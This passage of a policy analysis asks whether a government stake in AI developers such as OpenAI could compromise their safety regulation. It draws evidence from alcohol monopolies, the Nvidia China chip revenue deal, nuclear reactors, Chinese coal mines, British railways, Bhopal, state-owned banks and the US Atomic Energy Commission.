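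Those figures cover only the drinks that private shops gained the right to sell. If a state privatised wine and people bought more wine but less beer, total drinking would rise by a smaller percentage than wine sales. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* cites two reviews that linked privatisation to an increase in excessive drinking, but rates both as low quality. In British Columbia, areas where private shops made up a growing share of liquor stores also had more drinking and more deaths from alcohol.

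Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden all have state monopolies on most retail sales of stronger alcoholic drinks. The monopolies limit the number of shops and their opening hours, and do not offer discounts or promotions. Sweden's Systembolaget exists to limit the harm from alcohol and has instructions not to maximise profit, so a manager can sell less without failing at the job.

The health ministries in Sweden, Norway and Finland oversee the state liquor monopolies. Iceland's monopoly reports to the finance ministry, so health ministry control may help but does not seem to be essential. Pennsylvania also owns its liquor shops but has given them a more commercial role. A 2016 law let them price popular products more flexibly, run loyalty schemes and open longer on Sundays.

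Sweden earns far more from alcohol taxes than from the profits of Systembolaget, its state-owned alcohol retailer, and still restricts sales. This suggests that revenue does not inevitably make a government lenient. The restrictions cost the treasury less than they might seem to, because high taxes bring in a lot of money from each bottle.

Sweden owns all of Systembolaget and can tell it to put health before profit. A minority stake in an AI company would not give a government this control. OpenAI, for example, would still have to satisfy its private investors. It also faces more competition than Systembolaget, which has little at home.

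### The government's share of Nvidia's sales to China

The American government restricts exports of advanced chips to China because they could help the Chinese military, but it also takes a share of the revenue from some of the sales it permits. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and its competitor AMD joined the deal. In late 2025, the government let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

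Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress under oath on 1 December 2026 how he and Trump had negotiated the government's share of Nvidia's China chip sales (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Trump first asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and they settled on 25% (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Huang also said that he was not familiar with the military uses of his chips and would defer to the government on them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Nvidia therefore leaves the security judgement to a government that earns money only if it approves the sale.

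The arrangement faces two legal objections. The first is that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it rose with the value of their cargo instead of the cost of the service, and a percentage of sales also rises with the value of the goods. The second is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging fees for export licence applications.

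In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. An import tariff may avoid the Constitution's ban on export taxes, though a court could decide that it is really an export tax. Nvidia has little reason to challenge the tariff in court, since it wants the export licences.

By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200 chips. If Nvidia sold them all for an assumed $30,000 each, the government would receive about $4.4 billion. It has probably received far less. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing began admitting the chips case by case in August, but Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue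 from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

Critics in Congress say the government is selling its security policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in 2025 that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The haggling over a percentage suggests money mattered to the president, but Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks with China could also explain the approvals. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips are partial evidence that money was not enough, because the H200 deal did not cover them, although Huang said the company would pay 25% on those too.

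How the government collects money affects the conflict. Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration a fee when they apply for approval, and most of it is due whatever the agency decides. Under the Nvidia arrangement, the government receives 25% of a sale only if it approves the sale. If it charged AI developers a percentage of the revenue from each model it cleared, its reviewers would have the same incentive to approve, even if the government owned no shares. A general tax on profits would weaken the link between a single decision and government revenue but not eliminate it.

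The US government may take shares in Nvidia in addition to its claim on the company's sales. Trump told the New York Post in early December that he had thought about taking a stake. Semafor reported that White House officials considered the idea serious, but the president had not yet raised it with Nvidia.

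## Whether state-owned firms have more accidents

A lenient regulator does little harm if the company would have been careful anyway. Sanders expects a company with public owners to take fewer risks, and so cause less harm. Publicly owned power plants and water utilities in the United States broke slightly more pollution rules than private ones, but not every violation hurts someone. Accident records from reactors, mines and railways are the closest test of his argument.

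Single disasters can support either side. A private company ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, the Soviet state ran Chernobyl, and eleven workers died on the P-36 platform of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. Accident rates are a fairer guide, but only if the public and private companies did similar work under similar rules. Few such comparisons exist. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) describes a review by Matt Egan and colleagues, who searched more than 13,000 titles for research on how privatisation had affected health and safety in rich countries since 1945. They found 11 usable studies and no robust evidence that privatisation raised injury rates.

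### American reactors after their sale

In the late 1990s, many American states began to let power stations compete on price. Price-regulated utilities then sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers, which sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years. If shutdowns fell by three a year at the sold reactors and by two at the others, she would attribute a fall of one a year to the sale. She found that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced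 much more electricity, which one might have expected to cause more accidents.

Hausman suggests that the new owners became more careful because a shutdown cost them more. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour more than it costs to run. Its owner loses $480,000 for each day of shutdown, or more than $14 million a month. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs could often pass much of that loss on to its customers.

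The improvement may be smaller than she thought. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of her main measures. Correcting several problems with the data and methods made the effect of the sales much smaller, and also leaving out 2008 and 2009 made it statistically insignificant. This weakens the claim that the market made reactors safer, but it isn't evidence that the market made them more dangerous.

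Neither study provides much evidence about state ownership. An American "public utility" is a company that supplies the public at regulated prices, and private shareholders owned most of the utilities that sold reactors. The state-owned New York Power Authority, which sold two reactors in 2000, was an exception. Some utilities only moved their reactors to an unregulated arm of the same parent company. The studies mainly test what happens when a private owner starts to bear the cost of lost production.

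Hausman thinks her result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so their own interest in avoiding one is too weak. She warns that the result may not hold for a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has little future profit to protect. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a very large one.

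### State mines and village mines in China

Chinese coal mines allow a more direct comparison between types of owner. According to official figures for the early 2000s, about one miner died for every million tonnes of coal produced in large state mines. The rate was around three deaths in mines owned by provinces, cities and counties, and more than five in small township and village mines.

These figures mostly compare big, well-funded mines with small, poor ones, so they are weaker evidence for state ownership than they first appear. The large mines had machinery, proper ventilation and trained engineers. In many village mines, migrants dug by hand, and some of these mines had no licence. Local governments also formally owned many of the small mines and let private bosses run them under contract.

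State-owned mines were also under pressure to produce. In November 2004 an explosion killed 166 miners at Chenjiashan, a state mine. Relatives said managers had kept men working despite an underground fire because they wanted to beat a production target. Three months later, another explosion killed 214 at the state-owned Sunjiawan mine. An accident in a large mine endangers more people at once, which a low death rate per tonne can hide.

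Official figures show that deaths in China's coal mines then fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 316 in 2019, while output more than doubled. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (*The China Quarterly*, 2021), Wright considers it almost certain that the official data reflect real progress. He gives some of the credit to economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's better finances, but he thinks the state's commitment and policies were central to how fast and how far deaths fell.

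Closing thousands of small mines would have lowered China's average death rate even if no mine had become safer, but the large mines also became much safer. By 2019 the national rate was about 0.08 deaths per million tonnes, and large mines produced 80% of the coal, according to a government notice that Wright cites. Even if every death had happened in a large mine, the rate for large mines would have been about 0.1, a tenth of what the large state mines had recorded in the early 2000s. Most of these mines had belonged to the state all along, so a change of owner cannot explain the improvement.

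In 2005 the Chinese government also ordered its officials to give up their personal shares in coal mines, and several thousand admitted to having some. These shares created a conflict of interest because an official could make money by ignoring a dangerous mine. Officials reviewing an AI model would not personally own the government's shares in its developer, so they would be much less tempted to ignore its dangers.

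Local officials also had career reasons to care about deaths or to neglect them, and they seem to have worked about as hard on safety as their rivals for promotion. In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi found that accidental deaths in a Chinese city's coal mines rose and fell with deaths in its "political neighbours", cities whose leaders are assessed by the same superiors. The pattern stopped at provincial borders but did not weaken with distance within a province, so shared geology is an unlikely explanation.

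### Executives who used to be officials

A company can have political connections even if the government owns no shares in it. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed Chinese companies in nine industries and counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high government post. After adjustment for other differences, workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The pattern also appeared within individual companies as connected executives joined and left.

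*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports unadjusted rates of 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers at politically connected companies and 0.024 at others from 2008 to 2013. In years without a death, the two economists found no public report of a major safety audit at any connected company, while inspectors audited 4.6% of the others. After a death, inspectors were as likely to audit a connected company as an unconnected one. Connections therefore seem to have kept inspectors away before an accident but not after it.

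The protection depended on what inspectors' bosses rewarded. In 2005, Chinese provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion unless their area met its safety target. Deaths fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at other companies, almost closing the gap between them.

The size of these effects is uncertain. A company planning dangerous work may hire a former official because it expects trouble, in which case the danger explains the connection. The promotion rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths, and the same two economists later found that suspiciously few provinces reported death tolls just above the limits Beijing had set for them. NBER notes that the economists warned against drawing causal conclusions.

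This evidence suggests that ties between AI companies and their regulators could be a danger even if governments were banned from owning shares. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, when the government owned no part of the company. The agency's current director decides which models the June 2026 order covers. Nothing public suggests that Nakasone's appointment has affected those decisions, and a former official can also help a company take security seriously. Rules that only keep fund managers away from model reviewers would not cover such ties.

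### British railways before and after privatisation

From April 1994 the British government split British Rail, the state railway, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Critics feared that companies would save on maintenance, and that safety would suffer when one company owned the track and others ran the trains. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested these fears against accident records going back to 1967.

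Accidents had already been falling under British Rail. The number of fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre, for example, had fallen by about 5% a year. Evans extended these trends past 1994 to estimate how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had continued, and compared the estimates with the actual numbers up to 2003. His *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (OECD, 2010) sets out the results.

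| Type of accident | Expected on British Rail's trend | Actual | Difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as track workers hit by trains | 319 | 209 | Yes |
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | No |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | No |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 | Yes |

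Deaths in collisions and derailments were the one bad result. British Rail's fatal accidents had killed an average of 3.7 people each, and at that rate 10.8 accidents would have killed about 40. Instead 59 people died, 31 of them in one collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. With so few accidents, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The journalist Christian Wolmar used detailed accounts of Ladbroke Grove and the 2000 Hatfield derailment to argue that neither accident would have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but points out that it leaves out the accidents British Rail would have had if it had survived, which nobody can identify.

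Evans's method assumes that British Rail would have kept improving at the same pace, which nobody can check. Britain also gave its railway safety regulator more staff because of privatisation, so the private railway had closer supervision than the public one. Evans claims only that the data are strong evidence against the view that privatisation made safety worse, not that it improved safety.

Japan's experience was similar. After the country privatised its state railway in 1987, the new companies had 331 train accidents by 2006, compared with the 452 expected from the earlier trend, though this difference too could be due to chance. The count gives every accident the same weight, including the 2005 derailment at Amagasaki, where a driver who was running late took a curve too fast and 107 people died. Investigators criticised the private company, JR West, for harshly disciplining drivers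 who made mistakes.

Ownership looks even less important in later British figures. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counted fatal collisions, derailments and overruns per billion kilometres of train travel. There were 4.7 in British Rail's last full five-year period, 1987 to 1991, and 1.2 from 1997 to 2001, when private companies owned the track and ran the trains. Network Rail, a government-backed company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002. The rate was 0.4 from 2002 to 2011 and zero from 2012 to 2019.

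One identifiable cause is a system that automatically brakes trains when they pass a red signal. Drivers missing signals had caused about four fatal accidents a decade, and from 2002 to 2019 they caused none. The law required the system even though it cost far more than the value the government normally puts on the lives saved. A state that owned the whole railway could have installed it earlier, and British Rail had considered a more advanced version but judged it too expensive.

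A few fatal train accidents have happened since. In 2020 a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland, killing three people. Network Rail, by then a public body, pleaded guilty over the derailment and paid a £6.7 million fine. The *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from the RSSB, the industry's own safety body, notes that the railway had gone 13 years without a fatal train accident before Carmont. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* describes a head-on collision at Talerddig in Wales in October 2024 that killed a passenger.

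### The Indian government's shares in the Bhopal plant

Bhopal is closer to the American proposals because the government was a minority shareholder. On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide India owned the plant. The American company Union Carbide held 50.9% of the Indian company's shares, Indian state institutions held about 22%, and about 23,500 private investors held the rest. According to the American judge John Keenan, the plant made pesticides at the Indian government's request and with its approval.

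The authorities had plenty of warning about the Bhopal plant. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large companies, counted four serious accidents there between December 1981 and October 1982, one of which killed an operator. The state's labour minister nevertheless told the legislature in 1982 that the plant was no danger to the city. Reporters later found that the state had about 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories. The two who covered Bhopal were mechanical engineers who knew little about chemical hazards.

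The shares are a poor explanation for this failure. The state of Madhya Pradesh inspected the factory, while the shares belonged to national institutions such as the Life Insurance Corporation of India, which also owned shares in many other companies. No evidence has emerged that an inspector was lenient with the plant to protect the shares. The plant was also losing money, and by 1984 Union Carbide was planning to sell or dismantle it. Managers had cut staff and switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool. Hausman expects owners to neglect repairs in this situation.

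The stake did not make the plant safer either. State institutions owned more than four times the percentage that OpenAI has offered the American government, but any pressure they put on the company to repair its safety equipment failed.

The shareholding caused a clearer conflict after the disaster. Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987) explains that American courts dismissed 145 lawsuits, ruling that they belonged in another country. India had meanwhile passed a law giving its government the sole right to represent the victims. Lawyers for some victims objected that the government partly owned the company it was suing and had failed to regulate it. India's Supreme Court upheld the law in 1989, partly because independent public institutions held the shares and partly because nobody else could represent so many people.

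Union Carbide India paid about $45 million of the $470 million settlement in 1989, so the state institutions' share of the cost was small, about $10 million. The government had a stronger reason than money to avoid a trial, because a trial would have examined its own licensing and inspections. An American government that had cleared an AI model before a disaster would have the same reason, whether or not it owned shares in the developer.

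### Money, inspectors and protection

The major American railways' safety record worsened and then improved while they remained under private ownership. The economist Ian Savage found that in the 1960s struggling railways cut spending on track while running heavier wagons, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. Congress later gave the railways more freedom to set prices, which helped them afford repairs, and strengthened the federal safety regulator, which required them to make those repairs. Deaths among staff and at level crossings then fell.

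A government stake would help a loss-making AI developer in this way only if the company received money for the shares. It would receive money if the government bought new shares, but if the government bought existing shares on the stock market, the money would go to other investors. Under OpenAI's offer, the government would pay nothing for a 5% stake, so OpenAI would have the same losses and the same pressure to launch.

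Competition did not visibly make reactors or railways more dangerous, but both industries had inspectors who could stop a reactor or a train. The inspectors at Bhopal did not understand the plant, and inspectors rarely visited Chinese companies with former officials in top positions until someone had died. A government that owned part of an AI developer would therefore do more for safety by hiring skilled reviewers and protecting them from pressure than by appointing directors to its board.

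China's "no safety, no promotion" rules suggest that tying reviewers' careers to safety instead of the share price could be one safeguard. But miners' deaths are hard to hide completely, and AI has no comparable count. If reviewers' promotions depended on how few incidents developers reported, both reviewers and developers would have a reason to keep the number of reports down.

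## How governments use and supervise the banks they own

Governments own many of the banks they supervise, which can cause two problems. Politicians may have a state-owned bank lend where loans win votes. Supervisors may also tolerate risks or losses at a state-owned bank that they would not accept at a private one. Elections help researchers detect both problems because they change politicians' incentives on known dates.

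### Lending in election years

*Politicians and banks* (Dinc, 2005) argues that politicians can use state-owned banks for political ends more easily than other state-owned companies. Outsiders know too little about a borrower to tell a political loan from a commercial one, and the cost appears only when the loan falls due. A bank can also lend to almost any industry in any region.

Dinc studied the largest banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000, and counted a bank as state-owned if a government controlled at least 20% of it. Dinc compared how much state-owned and private banks changed their lending in national election years. Comparing changes in lending removes the effects of permanent differences between the two types of bank, and of any recession that affects both equally.

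The table shows how loan growth in election years differed from other years, as a percentage of the bank's assets.

| | Private banks | State-owned banks | Gap | Is the gap statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging markets | −3.1 | +2.4 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Developed economies | −1.3 | −1.8 | −0.5 | No |

In emerging markets, the election-year gap in lending between state-owned and private banks equaled about 11% of a state-owned bank's loans. More than half of this gap arose because private banks lent less in election years, so state-owned banks increased their lending by much less than 11%. The gap did not appear in the years just before or after an election. It stayed positive when Dinc chose the banks in two other ways, but was no longer statistically significant.

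Cole (2009), in *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections*, isolated the effect of politics more cleanly by studying a single country. Indian states must hold elections every five years, but in different years, so a national boom cannot explain why lending rises only in the states due to vote. Some state governments fall early or call early elections, perhaps when the local economy is doing well, so Cole used the year each election was due.

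In those years, state-owned banks lent about 6% more to farmers. The extra money went to closely fought districts. Districts that the ruling party had won or lost by 15 percentage points received 5–6% less farm credit than districts where the result had been almost a tie. In other years the margin made no difference. Private banks showed no such pattern, but they did so little farm lending that Cole could not rule out a similar one.

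State-owned banks' farm lending was only about 8% higher in scheduled election years than two years before an election, but their overdue farm credit was 16% higher. The extra loans did not measurably increase farm output. Kumar found in *Risk Sharing Through Debt* that they also left less credit for Indian manufacturers, some of which cut production.

The state legislators who gained from this lending had no formal authority over the banks, which India's national government owned. But state governments appointed members of the committees that coordinated lending in each state and often set targets for it.

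Lending through a bank also keeps the cost out of the government's budget. The Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020) reports that local government budgets in Turkey have shown no election cycle since the early 2000s, while corporate lending by state-owned banks has followed different cycles in provinces with different political loyalties.

### Party ties and seats on the board

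Politicians can also influence the price of a loan. In *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, Sapienza (2004) compared the interest rates that state-owned and private banks in Italy charged from 1991 to 1995. Many companies borrowed from both types of bank in the same year, so she could compare the rates each company was charged. She matched the remaining companies with others of similar size, industry, region and credit risk.

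State-owned banks charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points lower than private banks, a saving of €4,400 a year on a €1 million loan. A state-owned bank also charged less in places where its chairman's party won more votes, which is hard to explain without politics. The lower rates alone would not prove favouritism, since a government might want to support companies in poor regions.

German savings banks provide evidence from a rich country with strong institutions. Nearly every county has one, and local politicians sit on its board and on the committee that approves large loans. Most counties also have a cooperative bank, which serves similar customers but has no politicians in charge. *Electoral cycles in savings bank lending* (Englmaier and Stowasser, 2014) compares the two types of bank. Before county elections, the savings banks' total lending rose by about 2%, or €57 million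 for the average bank, and by 5.6% where one party had long controlled the county but now faced a close race. The cooperative banks' lending did not rise before county elections, and the savings banks' lending did not rise before elections to state parliaments.

The size of the German effect is uncertain. *Electoral Credit Supply Cycles Among German Savings Banks* (2015) estimates it at only €7.6 million in extra commercial loans per bank in an election year. Politicians' formal power seems to matter, though. *Electoral Cycles in Bank Lending Explained* reports that, among 294 savings banks, those with a politician as chairman or many politicians on the board were particularly likely to adjust their lending before an election.

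### What steering could mean for an AI developer

A government that steered an AI developer might ask it to release a popular product before an election, build a data centre in a closely fought district or delay a price rise until after the vote. The early release would be the most dangerous, because the developer might shorten its safety tests to meet the deadline.

The data centre is the closest match to the evidence from banks. The economist Daniel Carvalho found that Brazilian companies eligible for loans from government banks added jobs in politically contested regions before elections and cut them elsewhere, according to Englmaier and Stowasser. The companies wanted the government's credit, although the state did not own them. An AI developer that wanted permits, electricity or military contracts could have the same reason to please politicians, whether or not they controlled any of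 its shares.

A rushed AI release would be harder to hide than a loan made for political reasons. A bank makes thousands of loans that nobody outside it examines, whereas customers and rivals try out every major AI model within hours of its release. But they could not easily see whether the company had skipped a test to meet the release date.

State-owned banks are weaker evidence about the effects of a 5% stake. Dinc's study treats a bank with a 20% state shareholder the same as one the state owns outright, and counts any bank below 20% as private. In Germany, the politicians had seats on the board, which a passive stake would not provide. Keeping a stake small and passive would not stop informal pressure of the kind that India's state politicians used, or that Lutnick used when he asked technology companies to buy from Intel.

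### Lending through a crisis

A government's influence over a bank can also help the public. When private banks cut back during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, Brazil's state-owned banks lent more. The economists Nicholas Coleman and Leo Feler found that places with more of these banks' branches had better employment as a result.

Economists disagree about the long-run effect of state-owned banks on economic growth. A 2002 study by Rafael La Porta and colleagues linked government ownership of banks to slower growth. Panizza's *State-Owned Commercial Banks* used newer data and found no such link.

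Political lending appears weaker in some settings. Dinc found none in developed economies, and Cole found a smaller election effect in Indian districts where more people could read. But Dinc also tested whether better legal and political institutions explained the difference between countries, and found that they did not. He suggested he might have missed the effect in developed economies because local governments own many of the banks there and care about local elections, which his study did not cover. The later German results fit that explanation and suggest that strong national institutions do not prevent political lending, although the German effect is small.

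### Closing failed banks after the vote

Supervisors may also delay action against a bank until after an election. In a separate study of emerging markets, Dinc and Craig Brown found that governments were more likely to close or take over failing banks shortly after elections than shortly before. In the United States, Liu and Ngo (2014) found that banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The reduction was twice as large where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature.

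Private investors own almost all American banks, and a government has no need to take over a bank it already controls, so these delays are not evidence that ownership makes supervisors lenient. The authorities could have acted but waited, probably because bank failures are unpopular. An AI regulator could likewise wait until after an election to restrict a popular model, even if the government owned no part of its developer.

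Researchers can use German savings banks to test what happens when the politicians in charge of a bank also decide how to rescue it. If a savings bank runs short of capital, either the county can rescue it with taxpayers' money or an association of savings banks in the same state can rescue it. The association usually shrinks the bank or merges it with a neighbour, so the head of the county government, who chairs the bank's board, loses some or all influence over it.

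*The Political Economy of Decentralization* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2020) examined 148 such cases from 1995 to 2010. Local politicians were about 30% less likely to pay for a rescue in the year before an election than in the year after. The timing of the banks' difficulties was unrelated to elections, so the researchers could use the election calendar to compare the two kinds of rescue almost as if they had been assigned at random.

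Over the next five years, banks that the association rescued did better than banks rescued by their own county, and their share of bad loans fell by 2.9 percentage points more. The county-rescued banks lent more to inefficient companies and to companies with connections, and their counties had slower growth in incomes and jobs.

Local politicians also help run the association, but most come from other counties and have nothing to gain from preserving the troubled bank. This is good evidence for separating the state's roles, since politicians made better decisions about a bank when they did not control it. However, the evidence is about rescues, not how strictly anyone had supervised the banks beforehand.

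### Germany's Landesbanken

The Landesbanken are much larger regional banks that German states and savings banks own jointly. For decades their public owners guaranteed their debts, so they could borrow cheaply however risky their investments were. Under pressure from the European Commission, Germany agreed in 2001 to end the guarantees for new debt from July 2005. The banks borrowed heavily while the guarantees lasted, and several put money into securities backed by American mortgages.

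Many of those investments collapsed. SachsenLB, which belonged to Saxony, nearly failed in August 2007 and had to sell itself to another Landesbank. Bavaria put €10 billion into BayernLB in 2008, and WestLB, once the largest of the group, was broken up in 2012.

State politicians sat on the boards of the Landesbanken, but the federal regulator BaFin and Germany's central bank supervised the banks. The supervisors failed to stop them from taking too much risk, but they did no better with Hypo Real Estate, a private bank that needed an even larger rescue. The Landesbanken are therefore weak evidence that supervisors are more lenient with state-owned banks. They are better evidence of the effects of a public guarantee, and state-owned banks can keep some of the benefit without a formal one. Bocconi University's *Why Should European Governments Privatize Public Banks* describes research in which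 European state-owned banks borrowed more cheaply than private ones despite taking more risk, because investors expected governments to protect them.

A state can keep its bank even under a stricter supervisor. The European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest Landesbanken in 2014. When one of them, NordLB, whose main shareholder was the state of Lower Saxony, ran short of capital, its public owners turned down an offer from private investors and arranged a package worth about €3.6 billion in 2019. The European Commission decided that the package was not state aid because a private investor would have accepted the same terms.

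### What India's central bank could not do

In early 2018, a fraud at Punjab National Bank, India's second-largest state-owned bank, became public. Euromoney's *Give the Reserve Bank the keys after PNB fraud* put its potential size at $2 billion. Two jewellery groups were accused of working with bank employees and using fake guarantees to obtain credit from other lenders.

Many people blamed the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which supervises all the country's commercial banks. Its governor, Urjit Patel, replied that the law gave it much less power over state-owned banks than over private ones. In *Banking regulatory powers should be ownership neutral*, Patel (2018) wrote that the Reserve Bank could not dismiss a state-owned bank's directors or managers, replace its board, force it to merge, withdraw its licence or start its liquidation. The government appointed the managers and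 decided how long they stayed.

Patel argued that a state-owned bank's supervisor needs more power, not less, because lenders and depositors expect the government to back the bank and so watch it less closely. He said that after the Reserve Bank put weak state-owned banks under special restrictions, their managers felt free to tell the press that business would go on as usual. A private bank's chief executive in the same position could lose their job.

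The IMF and the World Bank had criticised the same gap in 2017, before the fraud came to light, so Patel was not just making an excuse. But the fraud is a poor example of the gap, because the Reserve Bank had identified the weakness the fraudsters used and had told banks in three circulars in 2016 to fix it. Punjab National Bank did not, and none of the legal limits Patel listed prevented the Reserve Bank from checking. Patel answered that no supervisor can watch every part of every bank.

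The Reserve Bank's greater powers over private banks did not guarantee a good result either. Later in 2018 it refused to let Rana Kapoor, the chief executive of Yes Bank, serve another full term. The bank still came close to collapse in March 2020, and the government had the state-owned State Bank of India lead its rescue.

Patel also clashed with the government that owned the banks. During 2018 it pressed the Reserve Bank to ease the restrictions on weak state-owned banks, among other demands, and he resigned that December, citing personal reasons. The dispute suggests that the supervisor was willing to be strict but the owner was not. In the American case, by contrast, the authorities had full powers but delayed.

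The state's role in Indian finance has since shrunk but remains significant, according to the IMF's *India* (2025). Indians call it "phone banking" when politicians call state-owned banks on behalf of favoured borrowers. The practice seems to have stopped, but Business Standard's *Public-sector banks need autonomy and professional governance to compete* (2026) warns that no institution guarantees it will not return. Business Standard's *FinMin sets up high-level panel to review banking sector, suggest reforms* (2026) reported that the finance ministry, which manages the government's stakes in the banks, appointed a committee in October 2026 to review banking regulation.

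Review of AI models in the United States is voluntary for every developer, so a government stake in OpenAI would not by itself give reviewers less legal power over OpenAI than over Google. The Indian problem could arise if Congress made review compulsory but exempted companies in which the government held shares, or let the fund that managed the shares overrule a delay. Patel's argument about guarantees would then be especially relevant, because reviewers would need at least as much power over a part-owned developer as over its rivals if investors expected the government to rescue it.

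## Whether splitting promotion from safety regulation worked

Several governments have tried to make safety regulators stricter by moving them out of agencies that also promoted the industry or collected money from it. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1975 and for offshore oil after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Japan did it for nuclear power in 2012, the year after the meltdowns at Fukushima. Also in 2012, the government took control of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant. The new regulator's treatment of TEPCO is therefore an unusually direct test of whether a separate regulator can be strict with a company its own government owns.

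### An agency that promoted reactors and licensed them

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, including the weapons plants that later caused heavy pollution. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and made the AEC responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the regulator's official history, attributes the rush to develop commercial nuclear power mainly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race".

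The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned no shares in the electricity companies, but it needed them to build reactors. It paid for research and lent them fuel free of charge for seven years, while members of Congress threatened to make the AEC build reactors itself if the companies were too slow. Refusing a licence therefore meant failing at another part of its job, which was to promote nuclear power.

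The conflict showed in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. Before the AEC had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC also refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor. In August the commissioners approved the permit by three to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily approve a permit before settling the safety questions, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

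The permit did require the utilities to answer the experts' questions before they could run the reactor. The reactor started up in 1963. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody outside the plant was hurt.

Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC after the 1956 dispute but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. A separate AI safety agency would have the same difficulty today. Congress instead made the AEC publish its expert panel's findings and hold public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were part of a bill it badly wanted, which gave reactor owners $500 million of government insurance beyond the $60 million that private insurers offered.

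### The emergency-cooling hearings

American utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, most of them much larger than any then running. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory workload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

Larger reactors were more dangerous if they lost their cooling water. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so without water it can melt. In 1967 an AEC task force accepted that molten fuel from a large reactor might escape the concrete building around it. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps in water after a pipe breaks, but engineers had barely tested these systems.

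The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s. But it took money from the project, and from other safety research on ordinary reactors, to develop the fast breeder, a new type of reactor, despite complaints from its expert panel and regulatory staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests on an electrically heated model. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90% of the water flowed out through the break. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail.

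Walker and Wellock recount that the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. It issued interim cooling rules in June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem. When news of the tests came out anyway, the AEC held hearings. They began in early 1972, lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The AEC's own experts disagreed publicly about the rules, and the final rules made small but important changes to the interim ones.

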